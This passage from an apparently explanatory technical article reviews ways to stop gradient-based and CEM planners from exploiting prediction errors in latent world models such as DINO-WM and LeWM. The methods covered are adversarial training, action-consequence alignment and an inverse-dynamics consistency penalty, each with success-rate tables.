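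They propose using a negative β to reduce overestimation, particularly when learning from recordings, but don't test it. This would require a good estimate of uncertainty in latent space. If the latent state omits the difference between a familiar door and an unfamiliar one, the estimate can't be higher for the unfamiliar door.

### Training the model against its errors

A more direct remedy is to execute the planner's bad plans, record what really happens and train the model on the results. Agrawal and colleagues did this with a simulator, using the trajectories that a gradient-based planner produced. They also tried adversarial training, which doesn't need a simulator. It changes the recorded latent states and actions slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

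minimize over the model, E [ max over small δ of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

This makes the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions change, and leaves fewer false minima for a gradient-based planner to get stuck in. The table shows success rates with replanning. The CEM results are for the original DINO-WM.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Trained on its own trajectories | Adversarial training | CEM |
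|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only on PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a lack of relevant data was not necessarily the cause, since this training neither closed the gap between predicted and true cost nor made the cost noticeably smoother. The planner may instead have found new errors after the old ones were gone, as new opponents did in Go.

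After adversarial training, the gradient-based planner matched or beat CEM on these three tasks and used about a tenth of the planning time. But adversarial changes that are too large can make the model worse. In a corridor with a glass partition, for example, a small change in position can completely change what happens next, so a model that learns to ignore such changes will fail to account for the glass. The results measure success with replanning, so they don't show how often a single long search would still lose a good plan.

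*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to predict what followed recorded actions and to compare those actions with alternatives. With the same planning procedure, this training improved LeWM and another latent world model in all the environments tested. It also brought the planning cost closer to the plan's actual result. The method requires access to the model's training, unlike a penalty applied at planning time.

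### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues proposed a check that leaves the world model unchanged. They train a small network to infer from two consecutive latent states which actions led from the first to the second. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the plan is inconsistent with its own predicted future and gets a penalty.

DINO-WM and LeWM predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks can lead to the same state. For example, moving two steps east and then one west ends in the same cell as moving one west and then two east. The network therefore recovers only the sum of the actions in each block. On TwoRoom, it predicted these sums almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

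The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + λ × average of (planned sum − recovered sum)²

The weight λ depends on how much the costs and the penalties vary among the candidates. Suppose the actions of a plan on Wall sum to 10, but its predicted states show a movement that normally takes actions summing to 5. The squared difference is 25, so the planner is less likely to choose the plan even if its predicted final state matches the goal. To rule out a bad plan, the penalty only has to outweigh the cost advantage that the model's errors give it.

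The table compares the check with simpler changes to CEM, all without replanning:

| Change | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Keep actions within the training range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stop after a number of rounds chosen on separate problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Three times as many candidates per round | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
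| Read the actions back | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Limiting the actions prevented some bad plans on Wall but made the other two tasks harder. Early stopping helped on two tasks, though less than the check did. With the check, CEM could run all 30 rounds and lost 10% of the Wall problems it had solved, compared with 52% without the check.

The check improved success in all seven combinations that had lost many problems, and the gain was statistically significant in five. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, success rose only from 37% to 41%, probably because adding up the forces on an arm's joints gives less information about where the arm ends up. With replanning, CEM's success rose from 70% to 81% on Cube but only from 88% to 89% on Wall, where the search already stopped early.

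The small network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and added 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time, respectively. But the check detects only disagreement between the actions and the predicted movement. If the model has missed a glass partition and predicts that four steps east move the robot four cells east, the recovered actions could match the plan exactly, and the robot would still hit the glass.

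The check can also make a sound planner worse. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, success fell from 67% to 52%, and on PointMaze with DINO-WM it fell from 100% to 92%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first executing the plan from every search round on about 50 separate problems, and adding the check only if the final plan fails on many of the problems that an earlier round's plan solved. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to carry out many plans that may fail, returning to the same starting position before each one.
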